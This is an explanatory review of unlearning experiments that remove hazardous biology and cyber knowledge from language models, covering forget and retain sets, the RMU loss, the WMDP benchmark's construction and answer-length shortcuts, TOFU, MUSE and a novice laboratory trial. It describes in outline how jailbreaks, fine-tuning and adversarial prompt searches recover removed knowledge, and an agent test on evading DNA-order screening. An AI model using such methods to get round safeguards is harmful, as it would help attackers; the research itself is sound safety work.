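# Forget and retain sets in experiments that remove hazardous knowledge from language models

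## How a removal experiment draws the line between hazardous and benign knowledge

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. The idea is older than today's large language models. According to Lizzo and Heck's *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), it began with privacy. Regulation may require a company to delete someone's records, but deleting them from a database does not change a model that has already learned from them.

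A later motive for unlearning is to remove knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or break into computer systems. Developers mostly train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users get around refusals with specially built prompts, known as jailbreaks, or by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on their own data. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue that unlearning protects better because a jailbreak cannot extract what a model no longer knows. Their argument was meant for companies that keep their models on their own servers. When they fine-tuned an unlearned model on cybersecurity text, it regained the lost performance.

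Researchers draw the line between hazardous and benign knowledge by choosing texts for the model to forget, texts for it to retain, and questions that test how well it does both. They do this because nobody has a list of hazardous facts that a program could delete one by one, and much of the relevant science is useful to both vaccine laboratories and attackers.

### Texts to train on, questions to score

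A removal experiment needs two training corpora and two sets of test questions. Researchers train the model on the forget corpus to remove knowledge and on the retain corpus to protect other knowledge. After training, the model should fail the forget questions and do as well as before on the retain questions. Li and colleagues used biology papers and hacking-related passages from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, as forget corpora. Their retain corpus was WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The forget questions came from their own Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which has 3,668 expert-written multiple-choice questions about knowledge close to real hazards. The retain questions came mainly from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

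The term "forget set" can refer to either test questions or training text. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, use it for test queries, including WMDP's multiple-choice questions. Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, use it for "the dataset used to define the unlearning scope", which for WMDP means articles. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) also uses it for the training text. So a remark that a benchmark's forget set is narrow may mean that the articles cover few topics or that the questions do, and these are different defects.

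The articles and the questions may not cover the same topics. Li and colleagues deliberately withheld the questions from their method because they wanted to remove a whole domain of knowledge using a limited sample of text. Readers can use the scores to judge whether this works only if they distinguish the corpus from the questions. The issue extends well beyond WMDP. Thaker and colleagues reviewed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% evaluate with forget and retain questions.

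### What the training does

Most methods minimise a single sum, which Pal and colleagues give in roughly this form:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}\big[\ell_f(x;\theta)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_r}\big[\ell_r(x;\theta)\big]$$

The model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, are $\theta$. The forget corpus is $D_f$ and the retain corpus is $D_r$. The forget loss $\ell_f$ falls as the model gets worse at the forget text, by whatever measure the method uses. The retain loss $\ell_r$ is small when the model stays good at the retain text. The weight $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between forgetting and avoiding damage elsewhere.

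The simplest forget loss, used in gradient ascent, is ordinary prediction loss with its sign reversed, so that training makes the model worse at predicting the forget text. Lizzo and Heck call this approach notoriously unstable at scale. This is plausible because prediction loss has no upper limit, so the model can keep getting worse.

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), the method that Li and colleagues published with WMDP, works on activations instead. These are the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token (a word or piece of a word) as text passes through its layers. RMU compares two copies of the model, the original, which stays frozen, and the one it updates. At one chosen layer it computes

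$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f \sim D_f}\Big[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f} \lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u} \rVert_2^2\Big]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim D_r}\Big[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r} \lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t) \rVert_2^2\Big]$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

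$M(t)$ is the activation at token $t$, and $L_f$ and $L_r$ are the numbers of tokens in the forget and retain texts. $\mathbf{u}$ is a unit vector with a random direction that stays fixed throughout training. The forget term moves every activation on forget text towards the same meaningless point, $c\,\mathbf{u}$, and the retain term penalises any change from the original activations on retain text. Li and colleagues found that updating only the chosen layer and the two before it was enough. They set $c$ to 6.5 and $\alpha$ to 1,200 for Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and $c$ to 300 and $\alpha$ to 350 for the larger Yi-34B.

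An earlier edition of the paper used a method called CUT, which steered activations on forget text in a direction meant to resemble a novice's. Further tests showed that the direction contributed nothing. CUT worked because it made the activations so large that later layers could no longer process them. RMU therefore replaced the novice direction with a random one and performed as well.

RMU's forget term applies to every token in the forget corpus, so a sentence on laboratory statistics in a virology paper gets the same treatment as the sentence that led someone to choose the paper. The retain term protects only what the retain corpus contains. For knowledge in neither corpus, the effect depends on how closely the model's processing of it resembles its processing of the forget text. The loss does not measure hazard or ignorance, and it does not include the test questions.

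### The retrained reference

In principle, researchers can check an unlearned model by comparing it with one trained from scratch on the original training data minus everything on the forget side. The retrained model never learned the knowledge, so a well-unlearned model should behave like it. Thaker and colleagues call this comparison the gold standard, but say almost nobody makes it for large models because outsiders often cannot get the training data and a complete training run costs too much. Researchers came to use test questions instead because they are cheaper.

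The substitute doesn't show what the scores should be. Thaker and colleagues point out that if some retain questions depend on the forget data, successful unlearning should lower the retain score. Without the reference, researchers can't distinguish this expected loss from collateral damage, which is the loss of knowledge they meant to keep. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) used models small enough that they could also train a reference without biology text. They stopped unlearning shortly after a model became worse at biology text than the reference, because they took any further decline to be general breakdown.

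But someone also has to decide what to delete from a reference model's training data. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) wanted a model without biology and trained two reference models on English Wikipedia. For one, they removed only the articles that a classifier had labelled as biology. For the other, they also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Either could reasonably be described as "a model that never studied biology", though they differ greatly in how much neighbouring science they were trained on.

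The size of the deleted unit also matters. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medicine from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters while trying to keep biology. They compared deleting whole documents with deleting only the medical tokens inside them. On medical text, the largest document-filtered model did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the compute. The largest token-filtered model did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than a seven-thousandth of the compute. An unlearning method that matched the document-filtered model would therefore look complete by that comparison but weak when compared with the token-filtered model.

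For weapons-related knowledge, *Deep Ignorance* (2025) provides the closest thing to a retrained reference, because its models were trained without text that a filter had flagged as close to biological threats. Shilov and colleagues report that the filter's classifier reached 44% precision at 98% recall, so more than half of what it flagged was benign, and that filtering removed over 8% of the training data. Deleting the flagged text also doesn't guarantee ignorance. *DETER* (2026), which again uses medicine in place of a real hazard, points out that filtering remains a proxy for what a model will learn from the remaining text.

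### Chance level

A model that guesses at random on four-option questions scores 25%, which is the floor for accuracy on forget questions. Pal and colleagues define unlearning effectiveness on WMDP as 100% minus accuracy, so a perfect result is 75%.

Drops in WMDP scores are hard to compare without accounting for the 25% expected from guessing. RMU took Zephyr-7B from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on the cybersecurity questions. The biology drop is about twice as large, 32.5 points against 15.8, but as a share of the original score's margin above 25%, the drops are almost equal, at 84% and 83%. Li and colleagues describe these results as near random, which is fair, though the biology score is still above chance. Random guessing on the 1,273 biology questions would score within about two and a half points of 25% nineteen times out of twenty, and 31.2% is well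 outside that range.

Chance may not be the right target, either. Someone who knows general biology can rule out a silly option without specialist knowledge, and a retrained reference model might do the same. The evidence is mixed. Rathi and Radford's filtered models scored around chance on two medical examinations. *Deep Ignorance* compares filtering with circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a trained model's activations on harmful text. Circuit breaking was slightly better at suppressing multiple-choice answers, while filtering did slightly better when the model had to complete a sentence without seeing any options. The filtered models may have known little but still used the options as clues. If so, pushing a model down to chance, 25%, removes some reasoning that never depended on the hazardous text.

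### Entanglement in the model and entanglement on paper

Entanglement is the degree to which removing hazardous knowledge also removes benign knowledge. It can have two causes, and a single score cannot show which is present.

How much unlearning damages benign knowledge depends partly on the model. Wybitul and colleagues call two domains entangled when they share structure inside the network, such as representations or parameters. Earlier studies had varied the data or the unlearning method and inferred the model's role, but Wybitul and colleagues held both fixed and varied the model. They trained six models of 254 million parameters on Wikipedia with a procedure that confines biology to a small part of the network, and varied the share of training steps that used it from none to all. Then they unlearned biology from each model with three methods. At equal forgetting, the models that kept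 biology most separate suffered about a quarter of the damage to other topics under RMU and a form of gradient ascent. The third method showed a weaker effect, a factor of 1.3, with overlapping error bars. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure may have changed more than entanglement, but since the data were identical, the difference in damage must come from the models.

The other source is the choice of data. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) defines an Entanglement Score from the embeddings (the model's internal summaries) of the examples in the forget and retain data. The score is high when the two groups scatter widely and their averages lie close together. The researchers obtained low, medium and high scores from a single model just by choosing different examples to forget, and unlearning became harder as the score rose. They worked with image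 classifiers, so the numbers may not carry over to language models, but the score would surely still depend on the choice of examples, because it is calculated from them.

Even in the experiment by Wybitul and colleagues, the choice of test data affected the result. They tested the models on medicine, chemistry and earth science, an adjacent domain they had left out of the unlearning training, and performance fell more there than on distant topics. If they had tested only the distant topics, hazardous and benign knowledge would have looked less entangled in the same models.

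A low figure for collateral damage can therefore mean that the model really does hold hazardous and benign knowledge apart, or merely that the retain questions lie a long way from the forget corpus. (*Entanglement* also has an unrelated use. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) it refers to links among individual facts in a model, and the most heavily linked facts turn out to be the least likely to survive one common unlearning method.)

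### One disease, four boundaries

Suppose a researcher wants a model to forget gout and keep the rest of medicine. Gout is a painful joint disease caused by crystals of urate, a salt of uric acid. The forget corpus contains papers on gout, and the retain corpus contains other medical papers that don't include the words "gout" or "uric acid". The forget questions come from a rheumatologist, and the retain questions come from a general medical examination. The table shows where four facts would probably end up.

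| Fact | Forget corpus | Retain corpus | Forget questions | Retain questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urate crystals in the joints cause gout | present | absent | present | absent |
| The human body breaks purines down into uric acid | present | absent | present | present |
| Colchicine, a gout drug, also treats an inherited fever disorder | present | mostly absent | absent | absent |
| Insulin lowers blood sugar | rare | present | absent | present |

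Only the facts about crystals and insulin each clearly belong in one set. The fact about purines is basic biochemistry, yet the keyword rule removes it from the retain corpus. The rheumatologist considers it part of knowing gout, while the examination covers it as something every doctor should know. A model that loses this fact scores better on the forget questions and worse on the retain questions.

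Colchicine is the more worrying case. Reviews of gout drugs mention that it also treats the fever disorder, so the forget term acts on that fact too. Papers about the fever disorder tend to mention gout, so the keyword rule discards most of them and the retain term gives little protection. Neither set of questions covers this use of the drug. The model could therefore lose a fact that matters to patients with the fever disorder while both scores still looked excellent. A retrained reference would settle what the model should know about colchicine only after someone had decided whether the drug reviews count as gout papers.

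Published experiments disagree about whether to remove the knowledge tested by MMLU's virology questions. Li and colleagues count these questions among those that a model should still answer after unlearning, but Rathi and Radford include them in their medical test, which a model should do badly on if the removal worked.

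## Questions that stand in for real hazards

In the gout example, the rheumatologist could write questions about exactly what the model was supposed to forget. Biosecurity experts can't publish questions like that, because good questions and answers about building a weapon would help someone build one. Li and colleagues therefore wrote the WMDP questions about knowledge close to real hazards, expecting that a model that lost this knowledge would lose the dangerous knowledge too.

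### What the questions cover

Li and colleagues began with threat models, which set out the steps an attacker would take and where a language model might help. In biology, the attacker chooses a threat, then designs, builds and tests it repeatedly until it is ready for release. The questions on choosing a threat cover the public history of biological weapons, published research on making pathogens more dangerous, and viral vectors, which are modified viruses that carry genes into cells. The questions on building cover the reconstruction of viruses and ways around the controls on biological materials. The benchmark covers release, the last step of an attack, only through the historical questions, because the subject was too sensitive to add more.

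The cybersecurity model has four stages: gathering information about a target, finding weaknesses and writing code to exploit them, breaking in, and keeping control afterwards. The chemistry model runs from obtaining ingredients through synthesis and purification to transport and use.

The first edition had 4,157 questions: 1,520 on biology, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry. The later edition has 3,668. Coverage within a field is uneven. Almost two-thirds of the cybersecurity questions, 1,455, concern finding and exploiting weaknesses, while only 21 concern gathering information about a target. Li and colleagues concentrated on exploits because writing them is often the hardest part of an attack, and less skilled attackers can reuse them. The choice is reasonable, but a model that forgot everything about gathering information would lose less than one percentage point on its cybersecurity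 score.

The researchers also sorted knowledge into three levels of hazard. The lowest is general science, such as school biology, which a model should keep. The highest is instructions for weapons, which nobody should publish, even as a test. WMDP covers the level between, which includes expert virology. Removing this level is meant to remove the weapons knowledge above it too, so a model loses some legitimate expertise by design.

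The line between hazardous and beneficial knowledge is contestable. Viral vectors, for example, are useful in gene therapy, but 345 of the first edition's biology questions, nearly a quarter, are about them. Li and colleagues acknowledge the medical benefits but think the general public would gain little from wide access to the information, though a hospital using an unlearned model might disagree. They propose giving approved users the original model and everyone else the unlearned one. They also mostly left defensive knowledge, such as biosafety procedures, out of the questions. For chemistry, they published questions but did no unlearning because they weren't sure the benefit would outweigh the damage to general abilities.

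### Precursors, neighbours and components

Li and colleagues had three ways to write questions close to the knowledge they couldn't publish. Suppose a distillery wants to test whether a model has learned its secret liqueur recipe without printing the recipe in the test.

A question that stands in for a liqueur recipe could cover a precursor, something a person has to know first, such as how distillers extract flavour from herbs. In WMDP, research on enhancing known pathogens is a precursor to developing new ones. The question could instead cover a neighbour, such as the published recipe for a rival liqueur. WMDP uses neighbours in chemistry, where a single topic can contain both mild and very dangerous questions, so the writers stayed near the boundary. The question could also cover a component, such as what one well-known ingredient adds to the taste. A cyberweapon also has several components,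 and WMDP includes questions about those with mainly offensive uses.

A model can fail any of these questions and still contain the secret. A person who can't extract flavour from herbs can't make the liqueur, but a model trained on a leaked copy of the recipe might recite it even if it can't answer questions about distillation. A model may also be able to reproduce the secret recipe but not the rival's. And a model that can't name one ingredient can still supply the others to someone who knows where to look up the missing one.

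### Keeping sensitive questions out

At least two experts from different organisations checked the quality of every question. Li and colleagues also asked specialists to flag anything they considered sensitive, and dropped those questions at once. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more specialists judged whether each question in those fields was sensitive. Outside lawyers helped the team assess the benchmark against US export controls on arms and on technology with military uses.

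This review makes publication safer, but it also removes the questions closest to the hazard. Readers therefore have to extrapolate further from the score to the danger when the review is stricter.

Companies can test for knowledge closer to the real hazards by keeping their tests private. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) sorts its biology and chemistry tests into three groups. The first is public and includes WMDP. The second contains private tests of knowledge with both benign and harmful uses, and the third contains private tests of work that relates directly to harmful agents or to deliberate substitutes for them. But outside researchers can't use private tests to compare unlearning methods, which is one reason Li and colleagues published WMDP.

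### From a low score to a safe model

Li and colleagues write that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use. They don't claim the reverse, because a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. The inference from a low score to a safe model needs three premises:

1. A model that scores low doesn't know the facts in the questions.
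2. A model that doesn't know those facts doesn't know the hazardous facts near them.
3. A model that doesn't know the hazardous facts can't give an attacker useful help.

### Whether the score measures knowledge

Some evidence supports the first premise. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the correct answers from the internal activations of models unlearned with CUT. At every layer, the classifiers did only slightly better than chance, so CUT did more than stop the models from outputting answers that were still easy to read from their activations.

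But a low score can also come from a model that has stopped working properly on the topic. Li and colleagues searched for strings of nonsense text that would make Yi-34B answer one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt. The original model answered within 50 steps of the search, while the unlearned model was still producing gibberish after 2,500. The researchers take this as a sign of robustness, and it may well frustrate an attacker. But the gibberish may also mean that the model is malfunctioning rather than just lacking knowledge, since a person who knew no virology would still answer in sentences.

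The multiple-choice format makes it harder to tell whether a model lacks knowledge, because a model can often guess the answer from the options. On WMDP's biology questions, always choosing the longest answer scores 46% according to *Deep Ignorance*, and 42% according to *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024). The latter paper also reports that options such as "All of the above" are correct most of the time. Its researchers examined 172 questions that gemma-2b-it, a small open model, answered correctly in all 24 possible orders of the options. For 39 of these, the model still chose correctly in every order when given only the options.

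*Deep Ignorance* reports the same test on three larger models, which saw the answer options without the questions and scored between 50% and 55%. One of them, Llama 3.3, has a reported knowledge cutoff three months before WMDP's release, so it is unlikely to have memorised the answers. All three answered the same 405 questions correctly. If their successes had been independent, the overlap would have been about 180, so they probably relied on the same cues.

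The researchers removed these 405 questions and called the remaining 868 WMDP-Bio Robust. The filter seems to have worked fairly well. By subtraction, the three models would score roughly 27% to 34% on the remaining questions if they saw only the answer options, which is not far above chance.

They then used the two groups to compare a model trained on ordinary data with two trained on filtered data. The strong filter removed every document that contained enough terms from a list of biological keywords. The weak filter used a classifier to readmit some of these documents in the last phase of training.

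| Training data | All 1,273 questions | 405 guessable questions | 868 robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

Even the strongly filtered model gets almost half of the guessable questions right, so a score near 25% on the full set looks odd. With RMU, Zephyr-7B, a model of about the same size, scores 31.2%. This is well below the score from the longest-answer rule, so RMU may have damaged the model's ability to compare options on this subject as well as its knowledge.

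*Deep Ignorance* also includes a version of the test, Verified Cloze, that hides the options. The researchers show the model only the question and calculate the probability it assigns to each of the four answers, adjusted for length. This version has 1,076 questions because the other 197 only work when all the options are shown. The filtered models scored at chance. Verified Cloze prevents the model from comparing options, but it isn't fully open-ended because the model never has to write an answer.

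The filtered models' low scores are better explained by a lack of biological knowledge than by too little exposure to multiple-choice tests. The researchers trained one of the models on almost 99,000 multiple-choice examples from MMLU, after removing those that matched the biological keywords, and its score on the robust questions rose by only about two points.

The cybersecurity questions may have a similar weakness. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examines which questions a model answers better after an attack on its unlearning. The correct answer was the longest option in 11 of the 21 questions that improved (52%), but in only 1 of the 7 that didn't (14%). These are too few questions to be confident, but if the pattern holds, some of the apparent recovery of knowledge is the model regaining its skill at guessing.

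Memorisation is a separate problem. Li and colleagues note that many biology questions came from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data. A model that memorised a sentence from such a paper can score as well as one that understands the biology. They suggest writing questions from papers published after a model's training ended. Multiple-choice tests other than WMDP can have these faults too, and *BenchMarker* (2026) presents a toolkit that checks such tests for leaked questions, shortcuts and writing errors.

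### The 122 withheld questions

Li and colleagues tested the second premise with 122 biology questions that they had removed while building WMDP for containing sensitive information, and had kept private. They gave these questions to Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B before and after unlearning with CUT. Both times, each model scored about as well on the private questions as on the public ones. The researchers concluded that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge.

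This is encouraging, but the test is small. With 122 questions, sampling error alone could move a score by about eight points in either direction, so similar scores could hide a real difference. More importantly, the private questions had the same authors, format and writing process as the public ones. They were ordinary WMDP questions until someone objected to them. If the authors tended to make the correct answer the longest, they probably did so in both sets. The result suggests that WMDP predicts performance on somewhat more sensitive questions of the same kind, but the test didn't measure knowledge that the authors would never have put into a question.

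CUT might also have lowered both scores because the vocabulary of virology alone disrupts the unlearned model, whether or not a question is hazardous. It lowered Zephyr-7B's score on MMLU's virology questions from 52.4% to 22.9%, although the researchers wanted the model to keep answering them. Since scores on these harmless questions fell too, the drop on both WMDP and the withheld questions doesn't show any special link between the two sets. A stronger test would use private questions written by other people in a different format, and an unlearning method that preserved ordinary knowledge of virology.

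### Whether a model without the knowledge can still help

The third premise is the weakest, because a model can use information that it doesn't store. *Deep Ignorance* used another model to write a question about each of 1,000 abstracts from WMDP's biology forget corpus. The questions were meant to be ones that an expert could answer from memory but a non-expert could answer only with the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract.

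Circuit breaking stopped models from using the abstracts, but no defence worked once the researchers also fine-tuned the model. *Deep Ignorance* points out that an attacker who can search for the right text could simply read it, so the model may add little. This is a fair argument for a single fact, but less convincing for a collection of technical papers that a novice can't follow.

Real attacks also take many steps, while each multiple-choice question tests one piece of knowledge. Meta gave four open models the WMDP cybersecurity questions and then practical tasks, including Cybench, a set of 40 problems from professional hacking competitions, and ten practice machines from the training site Hack The Box. Meta described the weaknesses in each machine, and when a model failed a step, Meta supplied the result so that the model could try the next one. The models had ten attempts at each task.

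| Model | WMDP cybersecurity | Cybench problems solved | Practice machines fully broken into | Average share of steps completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.5% | 7 of 40 | 0 of 10 | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 69.0% | 10 of 40 | 0 of 10 | 53.7% |
| Code World Model | 63.6% | 10 of 40 | 0 of 10 | 41.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.4% | 11 of 40 | 0 of 10 | 41.9% |

All four did better on the questions than GPT-4, which scored 51.8% on WMDP's first edition, though the sets of questions may differ. None fully broke into a machine. The model with the highest WMDP score solved the fewest Cybench problems, and the one with the lowest score solved the most. On the practice machines, however, the two models with higher WMDP scores completed more of the steps. Four models are too few to establish a relationship either way, but they show that ranking models by WMDP score can give the wrong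 order for practical work. Meta also noticed that gpt-oss-120b sometimes gave general advice instead of carrying out a task, so its practical scores may be too low. The models date from 2025, so their failures don't indicate what current systems can do.

Newer biology tests are closer to the help a person might want. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that a frontier model scored 43.8% on troubleshooting questions, compared with 22.1% for experts. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on three tasks that combine biology and software: programming laboratory robots, designing DNA fragments and evading the screening of DNA orders. Every agent beat the median expert on all three. The agents were strong when they could rely on published knowledge and well-documented methods, but weaker when a task needed new reasoning about biological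 data.

That pattern is partly good news for unlearning, which is meant to remove published knowledge. But these tasks take place on a computer, and a biological attack would also need laboratory work.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups: 77 could use language models and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but no protocols or technical guidance. The virus was a type of vector used in gene therapy, so the trial itself used a proxy for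 a hazardous virus.

The researchers chose the language models for their strong results on biology benchmarks, and safety classifiers were off. Even so, only 4 of the 77 participants with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

Other measures were more favourable to the models. In cell culture, which means keeping cells alive and growing outside the body, 68.8% of the language-model group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059). The language-model group also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 steps across four of the tasks, and a larger share of the language-model group reached the step in 21 cases. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with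 a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

Text-based studies suggest larger effects. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a 4.16-fold improvement for novices who used AI on computer-based tasks, above the top of that interval. The two figures measure different tasks, but Hong and colleagues found some likely reasons for a gap. Novices may not notice a wrong answer or know what to ask next, and the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show careful technique.

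The trial doesn't show that language models are harmless. Far fewer people finished than the researchers expected, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. The models were from mid-2025, and participants had just four hours of training with them. The researchers provided the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find. Some people consider materials the main obstacle to biological weapons. Li and colleagues reply that automation and outsourcing may weaken that obstacle, and that some kinds of knowledge help people get around it.

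The cell-culture result matters most for the WMDP inference. Hong and colleagues found the clearest benefit in this routine laboratory technique, and an unlearning experiment would normally try to preserve knowledge of it. A model could therefore fail every WMDP question and still give a novice that help, although the study did not test an unlearned model.

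## Fictional and copyrighted knowledge as a substitute for hazards

Many researchers test unlearning on harmless knowledge, such as facts about invented authors or the plot of a novel, instead of knowledge close to a real hazard. They can publish every text and question, so other people can check their work. Removing information about a person or a book can also be useful in itself, because privacy rules first motivated unlearning and authors have sued AI companies over copyrighted books. If the facts are invented, researchers know exactly what the model learned and when, which makes it practical to retrain a reference model without those facts.

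These experiments are evidence about removing weapons knowledge only if harmless knowledge is connected to the rest of what a model knows in roughly the same way as hazardous knowledge, and in several respects it isn't.

### Who's Harry Potter?

Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, tried to make the open seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model forget the Harry Potter novels. Their forget corpus contained the books (2.1 million tokens) and about a million tokens of synthetic discussions, blog posts and encyclopedia-style entries about them. They used no retain corpus.

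Eldan and Russinovich rejected plain gradient ascent because most words in a novel have little to do with its story. If a character says "My name is Harry", reversing the prediction loss on that sentence mainly damages the model's ability to predict how people introduce themselves. They instead wanted the model to predict what someone who had never read the Harry Potter books would expect. They had GPT-4 list about 1,500 distinctive names and phrases with ordinary replacements, such as "Skyball" for Quidditch. The model's predictions on the altered text became the training targets for the original text. They also trained a copy of the model further on the books, and lowered the target scores of words that became more likely in this copy's predictions.

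In the forget test, the model completed 300 prompts. Its familiarity score, which weighted details unique to the books five times as heavily as typical themes such as wizards, fell from 0.290 to 0.007. The retain tests were general benchmarks of common sense and school science, and the losses there were small. For example, the score on HellaSwag, which tests everyday reasoning, fell from 57.7% to 55.7%.

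None of these retain tests covers knowledge closely related to the novels. Eldan and Russinovich expected that the model might also forget the Wikipedia article about the books, and assumed that a developer could easily teach it again. Sample answers in *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (2024) include a denial that J.K. Rowling wrote the series, though many people know she did without having read the books. The benchmarks would not detect that loss. The model also retained more than the familiarity score suggests. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that questions in Russian easily elicited facts about Harry Potter.

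### TOFU's invented authors

Harry Potter appears so often in training data that it is hard to say what it would mean for a model to forget him. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) addresses the case of a more private person, such as someone mentioned in a single Wikipedia article. For this dataset, GPT-4 invented 200 authors and wrote 20 question-answer pairs about each, 4,000 in all. In a trial with 50 authors, most were born between 1970 and 1980 and had book titles with words like "whispers" and "echoes". The researchers therefore chose each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations in advance, and took title words from a database of real books.

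The experiment then has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a pretrained model on all 4,000 pairs, so that it learns about every author.
2. Unlearn 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors (2, 10 or 20 people, with 40, 200 or 400 pairs), using the remaining authors as the retain corpus.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the pretrained model on the remaining authors only. This is the retrained reference.
4. Compare the unlearned model with the reference.

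Maini and colleagues scored answers with ROUGE-L recall, which measures how much of the correct answer's wording appears in the same order in the model's answer. Fine-tuning raised Llama-2-7B's score from 0.36 to 0.98. The starting score shows that a model with no information about these fictional authors still gets more than a third of the available credit by writing plausible sentences.

The retain questions come in three groups: the other invented authors, real authors, and general facts about the world. On each group the researchers measure ROUGE, the probability of the correct answer, and a score based on the truth ratio:

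$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{\hat a \in A} P(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

Here $q$ is the question, $\tilde a$ is a paraphrase of the correct answer, and $A$ is a set of five wrong answers with similar wording. The exponents adjust for answer length. If an author writes historical fiction, a wrong answer might give the genre as romance. The ratio should be low for a model that retains the facts about the author and near one for a model that can't distinguish the answers. The model's utility is the harmonic mean of the nine retain measurements, so one very low measurement lowers it sharply.

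To score forgetting, Maini and colleagues calculate the truth ratio for every forget question in both the unlearned model and the reference. They then apply a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap, $D$, between the two cumulative distributions. The test's p-value is the forget quality:

$$p \approx 2\exp\left(-2D^2\,\frac{nm}{n+m}\right)$$

where $n$ and $m$ are the numbers of ratios from each model. A high value means that the test can't distinguish the unlearned model from one that never met the forgotten authors.

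This score depends heavily on the number of questions. If the largest gap is 0.2, the p-value is about 0.40 with 40 questions, which looks like successful forgetting, but about 0.0000002 with 400. Forget quality scores at 1% and at 10% therefore aren't directly comparable.

All four original methods failed even the easier test. When Llama-2-7B had to forget two authors, its utility looked stable, but forget quality never exceeded 0.01. When it had to forget 10 or 20 authors, some methods reached a high forget quality, but the models became unusable. Maini and colleagues warn that a model producing gibberish can score well on forgetting because it gives right and wrong answers similarly low probabilities.

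*Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports a much better result for a later method, a forget quality of 0.99 with two authors removed. According to Lizzo and Heck, the method trains a second model to remember the forget data and subtracts that model's outputs from the original's. The combined system gives answers like the reference model's, but the original model's parameters still contain information about the two authors, so the method would not protect a model that anyone can download.

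Another weakness is that the retain corpus and the retain questions come from the same pairs, so a model may be trained during unlearning on the same questions that are later used to test it. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) avoids this by keeping 400 retain pairs out of the unlearning step.

### News, novels and celebrities

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) replaced short question-answer pairs with long real texts. In one version, the model forgets some BBC news articles and keeps others, chosen at random from the same collection. In the other, it forgets the Harry Potter novels and keeps a fan encyclopedia about them. Lee and colleagues chose base models that had not trained on these texts and fine-tuned them on the texts, so they too could make a retrained reference.

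The evaluations test whether the model can continue a passage word for word, whether it can answer questions about the forgotten text and the retained text, and whether its outputs reveal that it trained on the forgotten text. They also test what happens when the forget corpus grows or when removal requests arrive one after another. The table gives ROUGE scores, out of 100, for the two sets of questions. Negative preference optimization (NPO) is a variant of gradient ascent that limits how far the model drifts from the original. The version of *Who's Harry Potter?* used here adjusts the model's outputs as it answers, without retraining it.

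| Model | News, forget | News, retain | Novels, forget | Novels, retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 63.9 | 55.2 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Retrained reference | 33.1 | 55.0 | 28.9 | 74.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO, trained to predict retain text | 54.6 | 40.5 | 0.0 | 22.8 |
| NPO, held close to its old predictions on retain text | 49.0 | 45.4 | 25.0 | 44.6 |
| *Who's Harry Potter?* method | 21.2 | 28.3 | 55.7 | 63.6 |

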